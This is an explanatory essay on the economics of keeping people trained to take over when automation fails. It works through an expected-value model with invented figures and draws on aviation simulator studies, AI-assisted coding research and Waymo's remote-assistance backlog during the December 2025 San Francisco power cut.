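# The Expected Value of Keeping People Able to Take Over from Automation That Rarely Fails

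## The decision and the basic calculation

A takeover reserve is a group of people whom an organisation keeps trained and available to do a task by hand if the automation that normally does it fails. Examples are airline pilots who practise flying without the autopilot and power-plant operators who rehearse emergencies on a simulator. The reserve costs money every year, but it helps only when the automation fails and people who have practised do better than people who have not. Better automation makes those occasions rarer, which weakens the case for paying, but it also takes away the daily work that kept people skilled. Whether to keep paying depends on the reserve's expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

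Software firms now face an acute version of this choice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. When the code is wrong or the assistant is unavailable, an engineer has to do the work unaided. The paper describes the same arrangement at Waymo, whose driverless cars complete rides alone but call a remote specialist when a road is ambiguous. In its economic model, a firm decides how much work to give a worker who is less good at it than the AI. Giving the worker more lowers output today but preserves skill for later. If workers cannot move to another employer, that skill has value only as a fallback. The model also separates capability (how good the AI's output is when it works) from reliability (how often it works). A firm needs its workers'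 skill more often when the AI is less reliable, and gives up more output by letting them practise on live tasks when the AI is more capable.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who automate a plant because they distrust its operators still leave those operators the tasks they could not automate, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong. Manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the judgement of how much to correct and when, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching may make the process oscillate. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does little to replace that knowledge. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary running. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated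 plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

That claim is about whether training is needed, and an organisation still has to decide whether it is worth the cost. When failures are rare, people get little practice, which widens the gap between staff who get refresher training and staff who do not, but the gap also matters less often.

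A weak human reserve is not by itself evidence that an organisation was careless or made a mistake. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models human reviewers and an automated checker looking for the same errors. In its numerical example, replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises the share of errors caught in normal running from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. Extra human skill then removes fewer errors, so the organisation stops funding routine practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation's reviewers catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent in an organisation with a less informative checker. The decision makers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it because letting practice lapse keeps their expected costs down. The figures follow from parameters that Gan and Gan chose, so they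 illustrate a mechanism but do not measure it in any real workplace.

### The formula

The expected net value of a takeover reserve in one year is

**net yearly value = λ × g × L − C − H**

with these terms:

- λ (lambda) is the failure rate: the expected number per year of automation failures that call for a human takeover. A rate of 0.02 means one failure in fifty years on average.
- g is the recovery gain: the rise in the probability of a good outcome, given a failure, from having practised rather than unpractised people.
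- L is the avoidable loss: the extra loss when a failure is not recovered, compared with when it is. Damage that occurs either way does not count.
- C is the yearly cost of the reserve, including any output the organisation gives up while people practise.
- H is the expected yearly harm from unneeded takeovers, meaning human interventions when the automation was working correctly.

The recovery gain, g, is the probability that practised staff recover from a failure, p₁, minus the probability that unpractised staff do, p₀. The expected yearly loss from unrecovered failures is λ × (1 − p₀) × L without the reserve and λ × (1 − p₁) × L with it, so the reserve reduces the expected loss by λ × (p₁ − p₀) × L, or λ × g × L. If p₁ is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.3, g is 0.4. An organisation that tested only its trained staff and used their 0.7 success rate as g would overstate the benefit by three-quarters, because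 it would count recoveries that untrained staff would have managed anyway.

A reserve is of little use against some failures. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically, and in that case L is small. Where a failure unfolds within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, people cannot respond in time however well they have practised, and g is close to zero. For such processes, she advised investing whatever a reliable automatic response requires, and not building the plant if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A reserve is most useful between these extremes. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot simply stop, but its crew may have time to act.

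H is easy to forget because it arises in years when nothing has failed. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. If the automation does the job better, each such switch does some harm on average. A rough estimate of H is the number of unneeded takeovers a year times the average damage from each, counting only the harm that the organisation would avoid by giving up the reserve. That harm could be small because, although practised people may intervene more readily, they may also do less damage when they intervene without cause.

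### The calculation for an invented organisation

Take an invented organisation that has automated one critical process. An unrecovered failure costs it $500 million, and for simplicity a recovered one costs nothing, so L is $500 million. Its central estimate of the failure rate is 0.02 a year. Practised staff raise the chance of recovery by 0.4, and a yearly refresher round costs $2 million. Then:

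expected benefit = 0.02 × 0.4 × $500m = $4m a year

net value before harm from unneeded takeovers = $4m − $2m = $2m a year

On these figures the reserve is worth keeping so long as unneeded takeovers do less than $2 million of expected harm a year.

The results behind this average are very uneven. A failure comes once in fifty years, and practice changes the outcome in only 40 percent of failures, so the reserve makes the difference about once in 125 years. In that time the invented organisation spends $250 million and, on average, averts one loss of $500 million. If failures arrive independently at the central rate, a manager who spends thirty years there has a 55 percent chance of never seeing a failure. That manager would see thirty years of spending and no return, even though every figure in the calculation was right.

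Setting the benefit equal to the cost and solving for λ gives the break-even rate, the failure rate at which the reserve just pays for itself:

break-even rate = C / (g × L) = $2m / (0.4 × $500m) = 0.01 a year

This required failure rate is one failure a century. The organisation can calculate it without knowing how often its automation fails, and then only has to judge whether failures are more or less frequent than that. This is still hard for a system that has never failed, and it takes methods that do not rely on a count of past failures. Harm from unneeded takeovers increases the required rate. If that harm is $1 million a year, the reserve has to recover $3 million a year, and the required rate rises to 0.015 failures a year.

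The central failure rate is twice the break-even rate, but overestimating the other two factors in the benefit could erase that margin, because the three factors are multiplied together. If the true recovery gain and the true avoidable loss are each 30 percent lower than the organisation supposes, the benefit drops from $4 million to $1.96 million and the reserve loses money, even if the failure rate is unchanged.

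### How far the reserve resembles insurance

Managers often defend spending of this kind by calling it insurance. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to spend money against a possible loss. Market insurance is a contract that pays compensation after the loss, self-insurance is spending that reduces the size of the loss, and self-protection is spending that reduces its probability. A householder worried about fire can buy a policy, install sprinklers or replace old wiring. An organisation worried about its automation can buy cover, keep a takeover reserve or pay for a more reliable system. The reserve is self-insurance if one treats the automation failure as the event to insure against, because practised people reduce the average cost of a failure but don't prevent it. Ehrlich and Becker also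 showed that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so an organisation with cheap cover against its $500 million loss has less reason to keep anyone in practice.

Paying for the reserve is like buying insurance in that the buyer gives up a small, regular sum to soften a large and rare loss, and a year without a claim does not show that the money was wasted. A commercial insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out to cover its own costs, and customers accept this because they dislike large losses. The invented organisation pays $2 million a year for an expected benefit of $4 million. Before counting harm from unneeded takeovers, that is a better bargain than an ordinary policy, and it would appeal even to an organisation with no particular dislike of risk. Below the break-even rate of 0.01, the reserve becomes more like an ordinary policy, which a buyer has to justify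 by something other than expected value.

Keeping people practised differs from insurance in what the buyer receives. A valid policy pays out when the insured event occurs, apart from disputes and insolvency, but in the invented case practice changes the outcome of only four failures in ten. Skill also decays between refreshers, so the same $2 million can buy a strong reserve or a weak one depending on when people last practised, whereas a policy stays in force as long as the holder pays the premium. Finally, people who are ready to take over will sometimes do so when they should not, which can cause the kind of loss they are meant to prevent. Insurance does not add this risk, except through fraud.

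Because the takeover reserve can fail, an organisation's aversion to risk is not enough to justify keeping its people trained, though this is a common argument for doing so. In *Reliability of Risk Management*, Briys, Schlesinger and von der Schulenburg (1991) examined protections that may not work, such as insurers that go bankrupt, sprinklers that do not operate and alarms with faults. They found that the standard relationships between risk aversion and the use of protection do not carry over to unreliable protection. This is plausible for the takeover reserve, because an organisation could spend the $2 million and still lose the $500 million. That outcome is slightly worse than anything that can happen without a reserve, so the reserve does not help a buyer who cares above all about the worst case.

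### Three kinds of failure

Failures differ in what people must do to handle them, and practice for one kind may be of little use for another. So far, λ has included all failures without distinguishing between kinds.

The automation may stop in a way that everyone notices, so people must do the task by hand. In this case, manual skill matters most, along with knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over from failed automation doesn't get that time.

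Alternatively, the automation keeps running but does something visibly wrong. People then have to diagnose the fault, decide which instruments and controls they can still trust, and override a system that is still acting. In 2005, the automatic systems of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that had left Perth pitched the aircraft up and down through thousands of feet. At one point the automatic throttle increased thrust, and the pilot had to pull the levers back by hand. The crew regained control and returned safely with 177 passengers. Australian investigators traced the problem to a unit that supplied flight data to several systems. Two of its sensors were faulty, one of them since 2001.

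The third possibility is that the automation acts wrongly and nobody notices. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for its effects until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. People need to check the system independently, which is hard. Bainbridge noted that in laboratory work on vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Trust in the system makes checking harder. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, so that people may favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*,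 studied the first failure after a run of correct operation, the situation a takeover reserve exists for. They distinguished wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which reflects complacency.

Refresher practice addresses only part of this. Gan and Gan distinguish between experts whose competence has deteriorated, experts who have not followed the current situation, and experts who defer to the machine. Practicing the task by hand restores competence, but it does not help an operator know what the plant has been doing for the past hour. Gan and Gan also cite earlier research in which training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, even among experts.

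The effect on the calculation can be large. The table splits the invented organisation's failure rate among the three kinds of failure and gives each kind its own recovery gain. All the figures are invented, and the totals match the starting case.

| Kind of failure | Main skill required | Failures a year | Recovery gain | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation stops | Doing the task by hand | 0.010 | 0.6 | $3.00m |
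| Acts wrongly and visibly | Diagnosing the fault and overriding the system | 0.005 | 0.3 | $0.75m |
| Acts wrongly without notice | Checking the output independently | 0.005 | 0.1 | $0.25m |
| All failures | | 0.020 | 0.4 on average | $4.00m |

Stoppages make up half of the failures but account for three-quarters of the benefit. Suppose engineers eliminate stoppages and change nothing else. The failure rate halves to 0.01, which was the break-even rate in the original calculation, but the benefit falls to $1 million, half of what the refresher round costs. The remaining failures are those in which practice helps least, so the average recovery gain drops to 0.2 and the break-even rate doubles to 0.02.

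## What training, simulators and staff on call cost

The invented organisation spends $2 million a year to give each of its 400 operators one day of practice. That is 400 operators × 8 hours × $625, the full cost of one operator's hour. Each operator spends seven hours of the day on a simulator and one hour running the real process by hand, which produces $1,000 less than the automation would in that hour. The table splits the total into parts, which are also invented.

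| Part | Calculation | Yearly cost | Cost per operator hour | Rises with headcount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' time | 3,200 hours × $150 | $0.48m | $150 | Yes |
| Instructors, one for every two operators | 1,600 hours × $200 | $0.32m | $100 | Yes |
| Simulator lease, upkeep and new scenarios | Flat yearly sum | $0.80m | $250 | No |
| Output lost during manual running | 400 hours × $1,000 | $0.40m | $125 | Yes |
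| Total | | $2.00m | $625 | |

The operators' pay represents the value of the ordinary work they would otherwise have done that day, so adding that value separately would count it twice.

The round therefore costs $0.8 million plus $3,000 per operator. Halving the number of operators trained cuts the cost by only 30 percent, to $1.4 million. It also lowers the break-even rate from 0.01 to 0.007 failures a year, provided that 200 practised operators recover from as many failures as 400 would. Each extra operator adds $3,000, compared with the average of $5,000, until the simulator is fully booked and the organisation needs a second one.

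C includes only the costs that an organisation would avoid by not keeping the reserve. If it needs the simulator anyway to train new staff, the reserve costs $1.2 million and breaks even at 0.006 failures a year. Where a regulator sets a minimum amount of practice, as for reactor operators and US airline pilots, an organisation can look for a cheaper way to provide each hour but cannot go below the minimum.

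### Practice on the real process

An organisation could avoid paying for a simulator by having people practise on live work, but in the invented case this would not be worthwhile. If each of the 400 operators ran the process manually for eight hours, the organisation would lose $3.2 million of output. Operators' and instructors' time would bring the total cost to $4 million, which equals the reserve's entire expected benefit. The process would also be under manual control for more than a third of the year.

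If better automation doubled the gap between machine and human output to $2,000 an hour, the one live hour in the refresher day would cost $0.8 million a year instead of $0.4 million.

People may also need more live practice as the automation becomes more reliable. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn when the AI fails on a case they are handling and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. The share of cases that people must handle to keep their skill steady is

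**h = γ / (φπ + γ)**

where π is the probability that the AI fails on a case, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, people must handle 67 percent of cases when the AI fails on half of them, 91 percent when it fails on a tenth and 99 percent when it fails on a hundredth. For radiology, the paper's own estimate is more than nine cases in ten.

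These high shares depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper relaxes this assumption by supposing that checking a correct output teaches some fraction of what a failure teaches. The required share still rises with reliability for any fraction below one, but sometimes only slightly. With a fraction of one half and the same equal speeds, the share rises from about 65 percent when the AI fails on a tenth of cases to about 66 percent when it fails on a hundredth. The model also covers only live work. A simulator can present a failure every few minutes however rarely the real system fails, so paying a flat sum for one can be cheaper than giving up output.

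### Savings from smaller crews

Very long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns to rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot should fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines might then need fewer pilots, which makes the proposal a test of how much an organisation saves by keeping fewer people ready.

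Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined each category of an airline's costs in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They found that having one pilot fly alone for part of a flight would leave most of those costs unchanged. The main obstacle to savings is the legal limit on how long a crew may fly. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed that limit, and they found no sign that regulators intended to. Airlines would also have to pay for new training and procedures. The aircraft would need systems to detect an incapacitated pilot, keep the plane safe until the other pilot took over, and reduce the workload of the pilot flying alone.

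The researchers also could not show that the arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A pilot's judgement can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. In one simulator scenario, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the error until the resting pilot came back. A fellow pilot also detects incapacitation sooner and more reliably than existing equipment does. Rutten and colleagues cited a simulation study in which the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it.

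This evidence is limited because some experiments had few participants and manufacturers did not share details of all their planned systems. EASA concluded on its project page that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It wants new cockpit technology to be proven first in flights with two pilots on duty. The agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

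A sleeping pilot is a cheaper reserve than a waking one but takes longer to become useful, so an organisation that cuts C in this way also cuts the recovery gain, g. Charging the second pilot's whole salary to the reserve would overstate the reserve's cost, because that pilot also cross-checks decisions on every ordinary flight.

### Paying people to stay attentive

Besides providing refresher days, an employer has to pay people to watch the automation for the rest of the year. Checking each case takes effort, even though nearly all are correct, and the employer often cannot see whether the checker is trying. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. In response, a firm might delay adopting the better system, let it run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose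 a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an earlier model in which an employer who wants human effort likewise invests less in the AI's reliability.

The bonus needed to get workers to check an AI's output rises as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose checking a case takes effort that a worker values at $2 and always catches any error. The employer can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, checking raises the worker's chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $20. If the AI is wrong in one case in a thousand, the bonus has to be at least $2,000. The employer pays it on almost every case,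 because almost every result is correct whether or not anyone checked.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version. If pay is proportional to accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that the AI errs. They also showed that under any scheme based on accuracy alone, the payment grows without limit as p approaches zero. For these more general schemes, however, the proven minimum grows much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p if workers are indifferent to risk. When the AI's error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the first minimum rises by a factor of a hundred and the second by a factor of three. Both results assume that the employer cannot observe effort or fine a worker for a missed error, so a firm that can watch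 its staff at work has other options.

Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors in a small, known share of the AI's output and pay a bonus for each one that a worker corrects. If 2 percent of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is $100, a worker who checks carefully earns an average of $2 a case, enough to cover the effort in the example, however rarely the AI errs by itself. Yin and colleagues warned that planted errors should resemble natural ones, and the scheme would fail if workers could tell them apart. It suits work such as labelling images, where a planted error does no harm if the employer removes it afterwards. Planting errors in a system that is steering an aircraft would be dangerous, so in aviation they have to be planted in a simulator instead.

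Constant watching costs the invented organisation more than it is worth. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or $876,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The watcher would mainly help with failures that otherwise go unnoticed, which occur 0.005 times a year. If watching raised the recovery gain for those failures from 0.1 to 0.4, the extra benefit would be 0.005 × 0.3 × $500 million, or $750,000 a year. This assumes that the watcher stays attentive, and paying someone to be present does not guarantee that.

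Monitoring takes less effort when people know where to direct their attention. Knowledge at Wharton's summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. If a system can detect when it is having difficulty and alert someone, nobody has to watch it, but the organisation needs enough people free to respond.

### The size of the on-call team

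Keeping one seat occupied at all hours takes several employees. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so each seat needs four people before allowing for holidays, illness and training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a much larger operation. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo did not publish what the agents cost, but at an assumed $50 an hour it would be about $31 million a year, or roughly $1.50 a ride.

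Waymo's remote agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. A low average cost per agent is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the scarcest skill.

A team has to be larger than the average demand because requests bunch together by chance. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 systems has an average of ten requests open at any moment, each occupying one person, and the requests are independent. The number of open requests then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent, individually unlikely events happen together. There are 20 or fewer open requests 99.84 percent of the time and 21 or fewer 99.93 percent of the time, so a team needs at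 least 21 people to handle all open requests at once at least 99.9 percent of the time.

Larger fleets need fewer people per system because random peaks in requests partly cancel out. With the same rate of requests per system, a fleet of 100 needs five people to reach that standard, and a fleet of 10,000 needs about 130, or about 1.3 per 100 systems.

That saving disappears when a single event affects many systems. If a common-cause failure stops 30 percent of the 1,000 systems, 300 requests arrive together, and answering them all at once takes 300 people. If a team of 21 spent three minutes on each request, the last systems would wait 42 minutes for an answer, even if no other requests came in.

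An organisation should add people as long as each one avoids more expected loss than they cost, rather than follow an arbitrary rule such as the 99.9 percent standard or always being able to cope with the worst case. If a seat for the invented fleet costs $50 an hour, or $438,000 a year, and each hour a system waits for help costs $50,000, the 21st seat is worth having. It helps only when at least 21 requests are open, which happens for about 14 hours a year, so it avoids about $700,000 of loss. A 22nd seat would help for about six hours a year and avoid about $310,000, which is less than it costs, so the team should stop at 21.

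If a common-cause failure also stops 300 systems once a year, the systems spend a combined 100 hours waiting when 21 people are answering. A 22nd person cuts that by about five hours, worth roughly $240,000. Together with the benefit in ordinary running, that is now more than the seat costs. A 23rd person would cost more than they save. The yearly failure therefore justifies adding one seat to the original 21, although meeting its peak demand would require adding 279.

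Those 279 seats would cost $122 million a year to eliminate 100 hours of waiting. Ignoring their small benefit in ordinary running, they would break even only if an hour of waiting cost about $1.2 million per system. It could cost that much in failures where a short delay kills people. For most other failures, it is cheaper to reduce the number of requests, make waiting less harmful, or pay trained staff with other jobs to be available in an emergency. Aurora described one way to make waiting less harmful, in which a truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request.

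### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo had adopted these checks out of caution when the service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

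In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that some signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The figure counts stops, not vehicles, although the summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation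 authority, described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. the same day, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking rides, so suspending it did not clear the streets at once. The agency believed its records undercounted the incidents because staff put emergency work first, but it acknowledged that the effects of the cars were hard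 to separate from those of the power cut.

In both accounts, remote support did not keep up when many cars needed help at once for the same reason. The cars could still drive, and most later continued without anyone retrieving them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

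It is harder to tell whether Waymo had too few people. It has not disclosed how many agents were on duty that evening or how many requests were open at the peak, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles. The usual demand for help is not public either. Senator Markey noted in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that none of the seven companies that answered him disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. If 83 cars, a tenth of those that passed through the area, had requested help at the same moment, they would have needed more people than the 70 agents Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

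The staffing rule can still narrow the question. Suppose that an outage like this one happens once a year and overloads the team for three hours, and that one agent can release a car every three minutes. An extra seat at $438,000 a year would then release 60 cars, at a cost of $7,300 each. Preventing a taxi passenger's delay is rarely worth that much, but preventing a 40-minute delay to an ambulance could be. Waymo would not bear most of the loss from a delayed ambulance, so a team sized to Waymo's own losses would be smaller than the city needs.

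Even with the city's losses included, adding seats would be expensive compared with reducing demand, which is what the improvements in Waymo's filing do. The company added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react earlier than it did that evening, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars inside it request confirmation less often. A software change like this reaches every car at once and doesn't require new seats as the fleet grows. It also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced for safety, so the saving is real only if the cars handle dark intersections well enough without it.

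Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others that day, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may struggle to do this, even with fewer requests or more staff.

The outage also strained the people who might have stood in for remote staff. Emergency dispatchers received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 percent more. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car that was blocking access to the burning substation. Waymo's own facilities lost power too, so it had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. An organisation that counts on the emergency services as free extra takeover staff is likely to find them busy with the same event.

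## How much a trained human improves the outcome of a failure

The recovery gain of 0.4 used so far in the calculation for the invented organisation is an assumption. An organisation whose automation fails once in fifty years cannot estimate the gain from its own records, but it can break a recovery into steps and consider how much practice helps with each.

### The recovery chain

Someone taking over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, still have time to act, and carry out the right action. Recovery requires all four, so its probability is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes success at the steps before it. The values below are invented.

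| Step | Practised | Unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the failure | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Understands it | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Has time left to act | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Carries out the right action | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Recovers (product of the four) | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The gain is 0.5 just after training. Skill fades between refreshers, so the average over a year is lower, and the organisation still uses 0.4 as its working figure. Everyone has the same number of minutes to respond to the failure, but practised people are more likely to have time left because they work out what has happened faster.

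Training that covers only one step improves recovery little, because the probabilities of the four steps are multiplied together. If the refresher day only drilled the manual procedure, the last probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and the other three would stay at their unpractised values. The probability of recovery would rise from 0.05 to only 0.13, because most operators would never reach the procedure. At the central failure rate, that gain of 0.08 is worth $0.8 million a year, less than half of what the round costs. The gains from improving each step on its own add up to about 0.18, roughly a third of the gain from improving all four together.

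Test scores can mislead for the same reason. If an instructor announces the fault and allows unlimited time, the exercise measures only the last step. Practised operators would pass it 80 percent of the time but recover from only 55 percent of real failures. Testing the steps separately and multiplying the scores can also mislead, because an operator who is slow to notice a fault has less time to deal with it. The most reliable test is an unannounced failure that operators have to handle from beginning to end.

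### NASA's figure of 157,000 interventions per accident

Airline pilots deal with malfunctions far more often than once in fifty years, and a NASA estimate seems to show how much good they do. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by NASA safety researchers in the magazine of ALPA, a North American pilots' union, estimated that pilots intervened "to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributed to an accident. The British pilots' union BALPA has repeated the estimate.

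The arithmetic is short. Holbrook and Null, in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, combined ten years of Boeing's worldwide jet statistics, about 244 million departures and 388 accidents, with two percentages. Observers on ordinary flights had found that pilots managed an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of them, and earlier research had implicated human error in up to 80 percent of accidents. Then:

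flights with a managed malfunction = 244 million × 0.2 = 48.8 million

accidents involving human error = 388 × 0.8 = about 310

ratio = 48.8 million / 310 = about 157,000

Not every intervention prevented an accident. If all 48.8 million had, jets would have crashed more than 13,000 times a day without them. The 20 percent covers any malfunction that required the crew to act, and *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) notes that crews recover from most of these seamlessly.

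The missing quantity is q, the share of interventions that prevented an accident. For each accident involving human error, pilots prevented 157,000 × q others. If q is one in a thousand, they prevented 157. If q is one in a million, they prevented about 0.16, which means human error contributed to about six accidents for every one that pilots prevented. The inputs to the NASA estimate don't help us choose between these values.

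Even a good estimate of q would not give the recovery gain, g, because q compares pilots who acted with nobody acting, whereas g compares practised people with unpractised ones. A pilot who had skipped a year of refresher training would probably still cope with most of the malfunctions that occur on one flight in five. Faults that common also keep pilots in practice without extra training, while the failures that justify a takeover reserve are too rare to do so.

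The claim that human error causes most accidents has the same gap, because counting the accidents that involve human error does not show how many there would be without humans. Holbrook and colleagues criticised Uber for reasoning in 2016 that pilot error is a leading cause of fatal crashes, so air taxis would be safest if they became fully autonomous as soon as possible. It is fair to cite the 157,000 figure against that inference, as a reminder of how much human work goes unrecorded when a flight ends normally, but the figure is a poor measure of what that work is worth.

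It would take too long to measure the benefit of training from accident statistics. Holbrook and colleagues cited estimates that, where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to appear in the record. Thousands of other changes happen in that time. Researchers who want an answer sooner have to produce the failures themselves.

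### Two pilots, a reduced crew and one pilot

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this in a Boeing 737-800 simulator in Oklahoma City. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues wrote in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that hardly any data existed on how many accidents crews avert. The team recruited 36 pilots from five airlines, all current on the aircraft, and paired them into 18 crews. Over two days, each crew repeatedly flew from Denver to Albuquerque through bad weather, with a live air traffic controller on the radio.

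The experimenters varied how many pilots were available. In some runs, both pilots stayed on duty. In reduced-crew runs, one pilot "rested" in his seat wearing a device that blocked sight and sound, and returned to duty two minutes after his colleague was alerted to the failure. In the remaining runs, one pilot flew alone throughout.

Crews faced unreliable airspeed readings, an engine fuel leak, a runaway rudder trim, a hydraulic leak, a broken generator drive shaft and the loss of both generators. Two of these failures triggered no alert at first. The other four triggered an alert, and two of those also left the crew without an autopilot. The researchers recorded how soon pilots began the correct checklist, which items they missed, how accurately they flew and where they chose to land. Pilots also rated their workload and how safe each flight felt.

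After the hydraulic leak, single pilots and reduced crews took about three times as long as two-pilot crews to start the correct checklist. Most of the reduced crews' delay was the two minutes that the experiment imposed, because only one of the six pilots left alone started the checklist before his colleague came back. The single pilots' difficulty was that the leak could disconnect the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while looking for the right page.

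Two of the six single pilots also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One meant to hold his altitude but selected the wrong mode and dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other worked through his checklists for nearly ten minutes while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet with no autopilot engaged and nobody actively flying it. Air traffic control had cleared that descent, but the pilot had not expected it to begin.

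The broken drive shaft tested pilots' understanding more than their speed, because it set off many warning lights at once and several checklists seemed to fit. Only the checklist for the drive itself included disconnecting the shaft, which prevents further damage and possibly an engine fire. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, half of the two-pilot crews chose that checklist first, compared with 17 percent in each of the other arrangements. By landing, 67 percent of the two-pilot crews had run it, compared with 33 percent of the others.

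Each arrangement had six crews, so those first choices amount to three crews against one. If crew size made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than half the time. The checklist delay after the hydraulic leak is firmer evidence because it was statistically significant despite the small groups.

Every crew in every arrangement landed. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reported the researchers' overall conclusion that even pilots flying alone landed safely after each failure, although they dropped tasks and made more errors than the reduced crews did. Some of these landings were less safe than that conclusion suggests. After the loss of both generators, two aircraft ran off the side of the runway before their pilots steered them back onto it.

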